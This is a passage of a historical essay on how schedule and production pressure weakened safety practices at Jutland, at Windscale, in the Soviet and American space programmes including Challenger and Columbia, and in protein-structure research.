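A turret was the top of a shaft that ran down through the ship. A diagram from Devon Heritage shows the guns in a *gunhouse* above a *working chamber*. A vertical *trunk* led from the chamber down to the *handing room*, next to the magazine. Men in the magazine passed propellant through a door to the handing room, and a hoist carried it up to the guns. The propellant was *cordite*, which came in cords packed into silk bags. A full charge for a 13.5-inch gun weighed nearly 300 pounds.

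A shell bursting in the gunhouse could set fire to any charges there. The burning cordite produced a large volume of very hot gas, which rushed down the trunk and lit any charges in the working chamber, the hoist and the handing room. Stacks of spare charges added fuel along the way. If the magazine door was open, the flame could reach many tons of cordite.

Cordite burns fiercely in the open but does not usually explode. In a closed space, the gas it gives off cannot escape, so the pressure rises. The higher pressure makes the cordite burn faster and produce more gas, until the compartment bursts and destroys much of the ship. This can happen within seconds, too quickly for anyone to shut a door that was left open.

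At Jutland, Lion nearly went through the whole sequence. A German shell wrecked its "Q" turret and killed or wounded everyone in the gunhouse. The dying Major Francis Harvey of the Royal Marines ordered the men below to flood the magazine. About half an hour later, the charges still in the turret caught fire, and the flames killed the men in the handing room and came up through a hatch. By then the magazine was shut and flooded, and Lion survived.

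Lion's chief gunner, Alexander Grant, had made this outcome more likely. When he joined the ship he found the same habits as elsewhere, and with Chatfield's support he brought back the old magazine rules. Naval Gazing reports that he then trained his men to supply cordite faster than the guns could fire it while following every rule. In Lion, at least, breaking the rules had not made the guns fire faster, because the supply from the magazine was not the slowest step.

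### Three ships at Jutland

Three British battlecruisers blew up on 31 May 1916, each after only a few hits:

| Ship | Time of explosion | Men killed | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefatigable | about 4.02 pm | 1,017 | 2 |
| Queen Mary | about 4.26 pm | 1,266 | 20 |
| Invincible | about 6.34 pm | 1,026 | 6 |

These 3,309 men were more than half of the roughly 6,100 British dead. Naval Gazing puts the German dead at about 2,500. The British fleet still dominated the North Sea afterwards, which is why *The Battle of Jutland* (Brooks, 2016) calls the battle a strategic victory and a tactical defeat.

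By Lanchester's rule, giving up safeguards to fire faster was a bad trade. Britain had nine battlecruisers at Jutland and lost three. The rule squares the number of ships, so if all nine were equal and fought together, their strength fell from 81 to 36. The remaining six would have had to shoot 2.25 times as effectively to make up the difference. The British battlecruisers shot badly, scoring 17 hits in the opening phase and taking 44, by Wavell Room's count.

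### The German warning

The Germans had nearly lost a ship in the same way at the Dogger Bank. A shell from Lion pierced the armour around the rear turret of Seydlitz, the German flagship, and lit the charges in the working chamber. Men trying to escape opened a door to the neighbouring turret, and the fire spread through it. Both turrets burned out and more than 150 men died, but the crew flooded the magazines before they exploded.

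By the usual account, the German navy then limited how many charges could be out of their containers and improved the barriers against flash. At Jutland, shells set fire to both rear turrets of another German battlecruiser, Derfflinger, and killed most of the men inside, but the ship did not explode.

The two navies therefore drew opposite lessons from one battle. The Germans had seen what a turret fire could do, while the British had seen most of their targets get away. But the British had also had a warning about fire. At the Falkland Islands in December 1914, flame ran down an ammunition hoist in the cruiser Kent, and a marine sergeant saved the ship by throwing a cordite charge clear and flooding the compartment. He received a medal for bravery, which made the near miss easy to treat as a success.

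### Handling, propellant or armour

Beatty first thought that something was wrong with the ships. Lambert took the title of his 1998 article, *"Our Bloody Ships" or "Our Bloody System"?*, from Beatty's remarks, and argues that the system was at fault. His main evidence is the Admiralty's own investigation, in which senior technical officers interviewed survivors and concluded that gun crews had ignored the cordite rules in order to fire faster.

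Some months after the battle, the Admiralty wrote to Beatty that safety precautions had come second to "the great desire necessarily felt to achieve a rapid rate of fire". Beatty was furious. He and his officers insisted that they had followed the rules and that the armour was too thin. In December Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who had commanded the fleet at Jutland, became First Sea Lord. He suppressed the finding and made the Admiralty withdraw the letter.

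The investigators were responsible for the navy's guns, ammunition and ship design, so blaming the crews protected their own departments, just as blaming the armour protected Beatty. But Grant had no such motive, and a summary of *The Autobiography of Chief Gunner Alexander Grant* (2024) describes ammunition handling across the fleet as "shockingly lackadaisical".

Wavell Room also says that John Campbell, who made a detailed study of the battle damage, agreed with Lambert, but the passage it quotes from Campbell only partly supports this. Campbell had little doubt that a flash from burning cordite reached the magazines of Indefatigable and Queen Mary, but that could have happened because of stacked charges, open doors or the nature of the cordite.

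British cordite was dangerous. The battleship Vanguard blew up at anchor in 1917 without being hit by an enemy shell, killing more than 800 men. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives cordite's composition as 65% nitrocellulose, 30% nitroglycerine and 5% petroleum jelly. The newer German propellant also contained about 30% nitroglycerine, so the chemical difference was smaller than Lambert suggests in contrasting cordite with a slower-burning German propellant based on nitrocellulose. But the newer German propellant had a better stabiliser, and the Germans kept most of each charge in a brass case instead of a silk bag.

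Nearly all historians agree that the battlecruisers' armour was inadequate. British battleships had thicker armour and similar ammunition-handling habits, and several took heavy hits at Jutland without blowing up. But MacKay and colleagues find that a hit from a big gun was about as likely to destroy a British turret as a German one. German turrets also burned, though the German ships survived the fires.

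There may be no single answer to how much each cause contributed, because a ship blew up only when several things went wrong together. Suppose that one hit in ten pierces a turret, half of those hits send a flash to the magazine, and every such flash destroys the ship. The risk per hit is then 5%. Armour that halves the number of piercing hits cuts the risk to 2.5%. Good handling that lets a flash reach the magazine after only one piercing hit in ten cuts it to 1%, and so does a propellant that explodes only one time in five. With these invented numbers, thin armour accounts for half the risk, and handling and propellant for 80% each, which adds up to more than 100%.

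Handling was the easiest of the three to change. A navy at war could not quickly replace its ships' armour or all its propellant, but Grant restored the magazine rules on one ship with its captain's support.

For Jutland, the documents support a limited version of the cause reading, in which beliefs about speed led crews to drop safeguards. Chatfield's report, written before the battle, gave speed of fire priority over ammunition, and the Admiralty later blamed the lapse on that priority. The description reading, in which competition itself does the damage, explains why the navy wanted to shoot quickly, since the German fleet was a real threat. It doesn't explain why Lion followed the rules while other ships facing the same enemy did not. There is little sign that crews used speed as an excuse, and they seem to have believed that open doors would help them win. But they believed in a gunnery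 doctrine with some mathematics behind it, and there is no evidence that Fisher's slogans led anyone to prop open a door.

### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

Windscale's two reactors, called piles, made plutonium for British atomic bombs. Each was a huge block of graphite with thousands of horizontal channels. Staff loaded the channels with uranium in sealed aluminium cans, and fans blew air through to carry the heat up a tall chimney. The first pile started up in 1950.

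In March 1954 the United States tested the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, and that summer the British government decided to build a hydrogen bomb too. Ministers hoped it would give them influence in Washington, which had cut Britain off from most American nuclear secrets in 1946. They also feared that an international ban on testing would take effect before Britain had a working design.

Britain was racing against a deadline more than against a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union were already far ahead, and nobody in London thought Britain could beat them. The deadline proved real when the nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958.

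### Trimmed fins and a new load

The fuel cans had aluminium fins that helped the air cool them. But aluminium also absorbs neutrons, which the pile needed to keep its chain reaction going. While preparing the first pile in 1950, managers found that they could improve its performance by removing some of the aluminium. Lowry (2017) writes that "the pressing timetable" did not allow them to send the cans back to the factory, so staff trimmed the fins at Windscale, taking about a sixteenth of an inch off each.

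The trimming came when Britain was still aiming for an atomic bomb, four years before it decided to build a hydrogen bomb. Popular accounts often wrongly present it as part of the rush for the hydrogen bomb.

The heat that a can gives off to the air is roughly

heat removed = *h* × area × temperature difference

where *h* depends mostly on the airflow. If the area shrinks while the uranium produces as much heat as before, the can has to get hotter. For example, if trimming removed 5% of the area, a can that had been 200°C hotter than the air would have to be about 211°C hotter. That is a small loss in normal operation, but it comes out of the margin available when something else goes wrong.

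The hydrogen bomb programme then added a more hazardous load. It needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen, which forms when a neutron strikes lithium-6:

lithium-6 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium

Staff put cartridges of lithium and magnesium into a pile designed for uranium. The lithium absorbed neutrons, so the pile needed the extra reactivity that the trimming had provided. Both metals also burn easily if a cartridge breaks open.

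Operators first saw unexplained temperature rises in the piles in 1952, before the Bravo test, and the heat came from the graphite. Sun instead says that the piles began to behave unpredictably, with sudden rises in temperature, because staff were using them to make tritium.

### Energy stored in the graphite

Neutrons knock carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. Physicists call this stored energy *Wigner energy*, after Eugene Wigner, who predicted the effect. It builds up for months in a cool reactor. If the graphite then gets warm enough, the atoms fall back into place and release the energy as heat, which warms the surrounding graphite and can set off further releases.

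After the surprises of 1952, operators began to release the energy on purpose. They turned down the airflow, ran the pile at low power to warm the graphite and let the release spread. Sometimes the release missed pockets of the core, and they had to heat the pile again. They had no detailed manual for this. Most of their temperature sensors were in the parts of the core that were hottest in normal running, but other parts were hottest during a release.

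### The fire of October 1957

Operators began a release in the first pile on 7 October 1957. The next morning their instruments suggested the release was dying away, so they heated the pile a second time. Some parts of the core were probably much hotter than the readings showed. At least one cartridge burst, and its contents caught fire.

The operators did not discover the fire until the afternoon of 10 October, when they opened a channel and saw the fuel glowing red. The fans that cooled the core made the fire worse by supplying it with oxygen.

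Workers pushed fuel out of the channels around the fire to stop it spreading, and tried carbon dioxide, which failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (2025) describes water as a frightening choice because the red-hot metal might strip the oxygen from it and leave explosive hydrogen. The workers used it anyway on the morning of 11 October. There was no explosion, but the fire kept burning, and the flames died down only when the workers shut off the fans.

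The cause of the fire remains uncertain. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the historian Lorna Arnold studied the government's papers decades later and concluded that either a uranium cartridge or a tritium one could have failed first. If it was a uranium cartridge, the hydrogen bomb programme had less to do with starting the fire, although the lithium and magnesium could still have fed it. No one has shown that untrimmed fins would have prevented the fire, either.

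### Cockcroft's Folly

The accident would have been worse without the large filters at the top of the chimneys. Sir John Cockcroft, who ran Britain's atomic research centre at Harwell, had insisted on them after hearing of radioactive particles escaping from an American reactor. Work on the chimneys had already begun, so the builders had to put the filters more than 350 feet up. The filters, which people called "Cockcroft's Folly", were expensive and awkward, and for years they caught almost nothing that anyone could notice.

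During the fire, the filters caught much of the radioactive dust. A common estimate is 95%, which would mean 20 times as much dust would have escaped without them. They did far less to stop iodine-131, much of which passed through as vapour, settled on pasture and got into cows' milk. The authorities had farmers pour away milk from an area of about 200 square miles. Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* credits the filters with probably preventing a catastrophe. This seems fair for the dust, but it is not an estimate of lives saved.

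Nobody died in the fire itself. Ragheb's lecture notes give an estimate of about 30 cancer deaths, in a population where some 2 million people died of cancer from other causes over the same period. A 2007 reassessment found that more radioactivity had escaped than previously estimated, and suggested about 240 cancers, fatal and non-fatal. Both figures come from models of radiation dose, because doctors cannot tell which cancers the fire caused.

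The filters are evidence that haste did not always prevent safety improvements. The programme was too rushed to return its fuel cans to the factory, but it still changed its chimneys halfway through construction to add the filters. Cockcroft had the standing to insist on the change, and he could point to a specific danger.

### What the official inquiry left out

The government appointed a committee under Sir William Penney within days. It sat from 17 to 25 October, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the second heating caused the accident because it came too soon and was too rapid. It also criticised the instruments and the way the Atomic Energy Authority had divided responsibility for the piles.

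Penney directed Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, which needed the tritium, so he was investigating a fire in a reactor whose staff had been working to supply him. His committee did not treat the weapons timetable as a cause. It might not have done so under any chairman, because it had nine days and a largely technical task. But Penney was a poor choice to examine whether his own project had put too much pressure on Windscale.

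Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, kept the full report secret because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and did not want Congress to doubt British competence. In November, the same month Britain tested its first successful hydrogen bomb, the government gave Parliament a shorter White Paper that blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on faults of judgement by the operators. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*, the full report stayed classified until 1988, and the interview transcripts for longer.

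Later writers have been more willing to mention haste. Ragheb attributes the accident to hurried design and construction in a nuclear arms race, but also wrongly describes the piles as power stations, so the judgement deserves limited weight. The trimmed fins are better evidence of haste, because the timetable determined how staff did a particular job.

The Windscale documents show *production pressure*, meaning pressure to meet a date or an output target that competes with safety work, but they give little support to the claim that praise of speed caused the fire. The description reading fits best, although the pressure came from a real deadline rather than a close competitor. Ministers chose to work to that deadline because they wanted the bomb's prestige and American cooperation, and they could have chosen otherwise. If anyone used the arms race as an excuse, it was Macmillan, who used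 it to withhold the report after the fire rather than to remove a safeguard before it.

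## Launch dates and ignored warnings: the space programmes

The Windscale deadline came from an approaching ban on nuclear testing, but space programmes have often worked to mostly symbolic dates, such as an anniversary or the end of a decade. These should be the easiest deadlines to move, since a rocket flies just as well a week later, but they are often hard to change because somebody important has promised them.

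A launch date creates production pressure through ordinary planning. Planners count back from it and give each group its own deadline. When one group finishes late, the next starts late, and testing and training usually come last, so they lose the most time. If someone then raises a warning, the manager in charge knows exactly what a delay will cost and who will be angry about it, but the danger is only a possibility. Waiving the check avoids the delay without addressing the possible danger.

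### The Nedelin disaster, October 1960

In October 1960 Soviet engineers at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan were preparing the first flight of the R-16, an intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, commander of the Soviet rocket forces, headed the commission in charge. By most accounts he wanted the missile to fly before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution, and Nikita Khrushchev was pressing him for results. Khrushchev had a practical reason to want the R-16 soon, because he had been boasting about missiles he did not have, but he had no practical reason to prefer early November to December.

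The R-16's fuel and oxidiser ignited on contact with each other and were so corrosive that a loaded missile could stand for only about two days. On 23 October, after loading the missile, the crew found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain it and take it away for repair, which would have meant missing the anniversary. Some specialists reportedly proposed this, but Nedelin refused, and the commission decided to repair the missile on the pad with its tanks full. Nedelin then had a chair brought out and sat near the missile while people worked on it.

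On the evening of 24 October, about half an hour before the planned launch, technicians reset a timing device that controlled the order of operations in flight. As the device turned, it passed through the setting that started the second-stage engine. Other safeguards should have blocked the signal, but the crew had already connected the batteries and opened the fuel lines, so the engine fired into the full tanks of the stage below.

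Nedelin died with dozens of others. An early Soviet count listed 74 dead. Later counts, which include people who died of their burns, mostly range from 78 to 126, and some Western accounts give higher figures. The government announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash and admitted the truth only in 1989. The R-16 first flew successfully in February 1961, more than three months late, so the hurry probably lost more time than it could have saved.

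Much of what we know about the argument over draining the missile comes from survivors who spoke decades later, so Nedelin's exact words are uncertain. His choice to sit near the missile is better evidence of what he thought. He is unlikely to have used the anniversary to excuse a risk he privately considered serious, because he took the same risk himself.

### Apollo 1 and "go fever"

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA scheduled the first crewed Apollo flight for 21 February 1967. On 27 January its crew, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, rehearsed the countdown in their capsule at Cape Kennedy. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA did not class the test as hazardous and had made little preparation for a fire.

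Technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure outside. That was more than five times the oxygen pressure in ordinary air, which is about 3 pounds per square inch. In space, NASA planned to use pure oxygen at only 5 pounds per square inch. The cabin also contained nylon netting, foam and a lot of Velcro, which all burn fiercely in that atmosphere. A fire started, probably from an electrical spark, although investigators never found the exact source.

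The inner hatch opened inwards, so the pressure in the cabin held it shut. Even before the fire, the extra 2 pounds per square inch in the cabin pressed on the hatch's roughly 1,000 square inches with a force of about a ton. In good conditions, the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the first report of fire, and all three men died.

The previous September, Hilliard Paige, a General Electric executive, had written to warn Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo spacecraft for NASA, about fire. The crew had also complained about flammable material in the cabin, and Shea had told the manufacturer to deal with it. Shea replied to Paige in December that NASA thought it had enough margin to stop a fire from starting but would have problems if one did, and he let the work go on.

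Engineers use the term *go fever* for a team's eagerness to proceed when everyone else seems ready. The term is now closely associated with Apollo 1. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff a few days after the fire, "We were too gung-ho about the schedule." He published this account in a memoir 33 years later, but it is more believable because he was criticising himself as well as others.

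Go fever explains why NASA went ahead with the rehearsal better than it explains the use of pure oxygen. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier because it made the spacecraft lighter and simpler, and had tested the Mercury and Gemini capsules in much the same way without a fire. By 1967 the practice had a good record, and people under pressure to fly in February had little reason to reconsider it.

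### Soyuz 1 and the memo nobody has found

Three months later the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died in Soyuz 1. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, and its leaders wanted a success around May Day in the year of the Revolution's fiftieth anniversary. The plan was for two Soyuz spacecraft to dock and two cosmonauts to cross from one to the other. Leonid Brezhnev and Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw the defence industry, pressed for the flight. Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, and the state commission approved it.

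Three failed uncrewed tests had given enough warning about the Soyuz spacecraft. In November 1966, the first lost control of its orientation and self-destructed during descent. In December, the rocket carrying the second failed to lift off, and the escape system then fired and set the pad alight, killing at least one person. The third flew in February 1967, but a hole burned through its heat shield and it sank in the Aral Sea. Mishin and the commission waived the requirement for a clean uncrewed flight before a crewed one.

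Komarov took off on 23 April. One of his two solar panels failed to open, leaving the spacecraft short of power, so controllers called off the launch of a second Soyuz and brought him home. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve failed to open properly, and he died in the crash. The second Soyuz probably had the same parachute fault, so cancelling its launch may have saved its three cosmonauts.

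*Starman*, a 1998 biography of Yuri Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, gives a more dramatic version. In it, inspectors list 203 faults, Gagarin helps to send a memo about them up through the KGB, and Komarov flies only because Gagarin, his backup, would otherwise have to take his place. Komarov dies cursing the people who sent him. This account depends heavily on the memories of one retired KGB officer. Nobody has produced the memo, the published transcripts show Komarov calm, and the historian Asif Siddiqi has doubted much of the story. The diary of Nikolai Kamanin, who supervised the cosmonauts' training, is a better source, and it records his unease about the flight but no conspiracy to stop it.

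Fear of the Americans does not explain the date well. NASA had grounded Apollo after the fire, which gave the Soviet Union more time than it had enjoyed in years. Soviet leaders may have seen a chance to pull ahead, but another uncrewed test would have taken a few months, and Apollo did not fly a crew until October 1968.

### The O-rings on Challenger

The Moon race was long over when the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, published enough testimony for us to trace nine years of decisions about one weak part.

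Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters consisted of stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap within a fraction of a second, with the second ring as a backup. In 1977 a test by the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, showed that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable in 1979, but NASA kept it.

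In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that the second ring might not work as a backup. Its rules required a backup, so in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch, it waived that requirement. Two shuttle officials told investigators that NASA did this to let the flight go ahead. The official who signed the waiver denied it.

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. When burnt rings were found in recovered boosters, Thiokol and NASA worked out how much burning they could accept. In 1984 they calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later described the margin as a factor of two and a half. He got this by comparing a newer test, in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing,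 with the worst damage to the joints between segments, which was 0.053 inches.

On a flight in April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, and the ring never sealed. The second ring held, although the gas damaged it too. Mulloy responded with a *launch constraint*, a formal hold on flying until managers had dealt with the problem, but then waived it for six flights in a row. He and his colleagues thought the cause was a leak test that could miss a bad seal, and they had raised the test pressure to fix it.

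The other warning was that the rings sealed more slowly in the cold. A booster joint needed to seal in well under a second. In bench tests at 100°F, a squeezed ring stayed in contact with the metal as the metal moved away. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

The flight records also linked cold to damage. Heat had damaged the rings between segments on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. On the eve of the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage. Because damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter much. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had been warm.

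NASA had raised the pressure used in its leak tests, and the higher pressure probably caused some damage by blowing holes in the protective putty. But flight records alone still show a link between cold and damage in the 15 flights after the pressure was raised for the joints between segments. Six of these flights had damage, including all four of the cold ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 90 chance that all four cold flights would be among the six.

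### The call on the eve of launch

NASA had postponed the launch from 27 January because of crosswinds and reset it for 9.38 the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F. The forecast alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, and that evening they held a conference call with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. According to the Rogers Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

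His objection had some basis. Gas had also got past a ring on a 75°F flight, and Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued hardest for delay, admitted he could not quantify his concern. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching.

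No one had invited NASA's safety staff to the call. Late that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to discuss the weather where the recovery ships were waiting, but they did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior NASA official responsible for the launch, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The joints were at about 31°F at launch.

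An earlier section described how a safety manager can lose an argument because she has to prove that waiting is worthwhile. Lund told the commission that this had happened to him. For years Marshall had made Thiokol prove that its boosters were ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, saw that this was impossible. Only one of the six joints between segments failed on Challenger, so even the accident would not have proved that the joints could not hold in the cold.

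### A flight rate instead of a race

The pressure to launch Challenger came less from its own launch date than from the number of flights scheduled after it. President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the first priority was to make the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective in providing routine access to space." In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. It had scheduled 15 for 1986.

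The Rogers Commission found that the shuttle programme was already struggling at nine flights a year. NASA was short of spare parts, and technicians had taken 45 parts from other shuttles to prepare Challenger. Some contractors' staff were working 72 hours a week or more. NASA's two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the reviewers could not consider the new O-ring damage that technicians later found in that shuttle's boosters.

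After the accident, a rumour spread that the White House had wanted Challenger in orbit for Reagan's State of the Union address. The commission questioned everyone who had played a key role in the decision and found no evidence of outside pressure to launch that day. But NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records the commission's view that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put "a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

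Congress was blunter. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations" and that Congress and the administration had helped create that drive. It also said that they had wanted "internationally competitive flight costs", which qualifies the idea that the shuttle had no rival. Europe's Ariane rocket was by then competing with it for commercial satellites. But a few months' delay would not have given Ariane a decisive advantage, and the managers who testified about the call talked about temperatures and launch rules, not Europe.

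Competition between contractors could help or harm safety. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors that NASA might give the booster contract to another company if Thiokol did not fix the joint quickly, so the threat of a rival was a reason to do the safety work. Six months later, the commission concluded, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers "to accommodate a major customer".

Challenger therefore shows that production pressure can reduce a safety margin without a close race, which is evidence that competition is not the only danger. It is less clear that the way people talked about the Shuttle caused the harm. In 1983 James Beggs, then the head of NASA, argued for starting work on a space station by saying that "the Shuttle is now operational", although it was still an experimental vehicle. Talk like this made a high flight rate sound reasonable. But NASA had also promised customers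 launches and built its budgets around frequent flights, and those commitments would have put pressure on its managers even if nobody had called the flights "routine".

### Whether the managers broke the rules

Research by the sociologist Diane Vaughan casts doubt on the natural reading of these events, that managers knew the danger and gambled. Feynman called their reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return made them more willing to lower their standards. Vaughan expected to find something similar when she began looking for a case in which an organisation broke rules to reach its goals. She told Times Higher Education, in *Risk in the rules*, that she had instead found "actions completely consistent with NASA rules".

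At NASA, for example, a waiver was a formal procedure with its own paperwork and review, though the word suggests a decision to ignore a requirement. Vaughan thought the commission had mistaken normal practice for misconduct. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she called what had happened the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers saw a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, studied it, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. They then judged the next sign against what they had just accepted, not against the original design, so they came to treat a little burning as normal, and then somewhat more.

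Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now. A flight with booster damage was often followed by one without it, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. The worst damage came in unusual conditions that engineers did not expect to recur, such as record cold in Florida. Other damage happened so often that the boosters seemed to be behaving as predicted. Senior officials relied on the project's own engineers for information, so each level of review tended to approve what the level below had already accepted.

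She still blames the schedule in part. She describes a *culture of production*, in which meeting deadlines and controlling costs had become part of doing a good job. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but not for an ambiguous problem that the shuttle had so far survived. This is probably the most useful finding here about how pressure works, since most warnings of a first disaster are ambiguous.

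But the managers Vaughan describes did not follow every rule. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the programme level, and the Rogers Commission found that Marshall had not done so. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought Reinartz might have violated policy by not reporting the eve-of-launch call. Vaughan is also slightly unfair when she says the commission treated the schedule pressure as NASA's own creation, since the commission blamed the nation's reliance on the shuttle in its recommendation on the flight rate.

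The House committee had a more basic disagreement with the commission, which had stressed that the people at the top did not know about the objections. The committee replied that NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the O-rings in August 1985, and that the real failure was several years of poor technical judgement. The committee's view is hard to dispute, because the commission itself thought the briefing should have been enough to require a repair before the next flight.

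These accounts imply very different remedies. If managers knowingly broke rules, NASA could replace them and punish the next offenders. But Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that punishment does little to deter people who do not think they are doing anything wrong. In that case, someone with enough independence to act on the findings has to compare current practice with the original standard.

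### Columbia

NASA reduced its flight rate and reorganised its safety offices after Challenger. In January 2003 a piece of foam fell from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck its wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that managers had been working towards 19 February 2004, the date by which NASA had promised to launch a major part of the International Space Station. The board thought this pressure might have influenced their decision to keep flying after a foam strike in October 2002. It also found strong parallels with Challenger, but these are not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she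 wrote most of the chapter that draws the comparison.

### Apollo after the fire

NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire is the best evidence that a prestige deadline need not destroy a safety margin. NASA did not fly another crew for 21 months. Engineers replaced much of the flammable material, protected the wiring and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. On the launch pad they filled the cabin with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

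NASA could do this partly because Kennedy's deadline was the end of the decade. In January 1967 that was almost three years away, so NASA could give up the February flight without breaking his promise. The pause also delayed the programme less than it seemed to. Neither the Saturn V rocket nor the lunar lander was ready to fly, so engineers could rebuild the capsule while they waited. After three deaths, it was also harder to dismiss engineers' worries.

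NASA was still in a hurry in 1968. That April the second Saturn V shook violently and two of its engines shut down early. NASA put a crew on the next one and sent it round the Moon that December, partly because the lander was late and partly because American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might get there first. Before that flight, NASA's engineers traced both faults and tested the repairs on the ground.

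## Larger samples, and fast programmes that kept their safeguards

Historians study Jutland, Windscale and Challenger because something went wrong. Such cases can show how haste contributed to a particular disaster, but not how often it leads to one, because they leave out hurried projects that ended well and unhurried ones that failed.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects have tight schedules, and that one project in a hundred has a serious accident whatever its schedule. Nine of the ten accidents will then involve a tight schedule. Anyone who reads only the accident reports will find haste in most of them, even though haste makes no difference in this example. Comparing accident rates shows this, because 9 in 900 and 1 in 100 are the same rate.

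Shuttle managers made a similar mistake before the Challenger launch, when they looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. Leaving out the successes hid a real danger there, but the same omission can also make haste look more dangerous than it is. Hindsight adds to this effect, because investigators look for schedule pressure after an accident and most large projects have some.

A better test starts with a sample that includes both good and bad outcomes. Two fields keep suitable records: structural biology, where an archive grades every result, and drug regulation, where officials record when they approved each drug and what happened afterwards.

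### Racing to solve proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by growing a crystal, firing X-rays at it and fitting a model to the resulting pattern. They deposit the structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures to study whether competition to publish first lowers quality. Their quality index combines how detailed the data are, how well the model fits data the scientist had set aside, and what share of the bond angles are implausible.

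Hill and Stein counted a race when one team's structure of a protein became public after another team had deposited its own. About 7% of the structures were in such a race. But scientists respond to the rivals they expect, whether or not those rivals exist. So Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's "potential", meaning how often other papers would cite its structure. They used only facts available beforehand, such as the protein's species and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins with high potential were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those with low potential.

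The table gives the main results. High and low potential here mean the 90th and 10th percentiles.

| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern among less competitive groups | More than 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human against other proteins, through competition | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

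Important proteins may be harder to solve, which could explain their lower quality, but adjusting for size and complexity reduced the first quality gap by only a tenth. The second row provides a stronger check using structural-genomics groups, which have public money to cover as many proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply. If important proteins are equally hard for everyone, the difference in steepness is due to competition.

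Structures that were actually in a race were not measurably worse than the rest, which fits the argument less well. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise, because whether a race occurred is a poor guide to whether the scientists feared one. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the case rests on indirect measures of competition. The overall pattern might also arise because journals accept rougher structures for important proteins, although it held among papers in the same journal.

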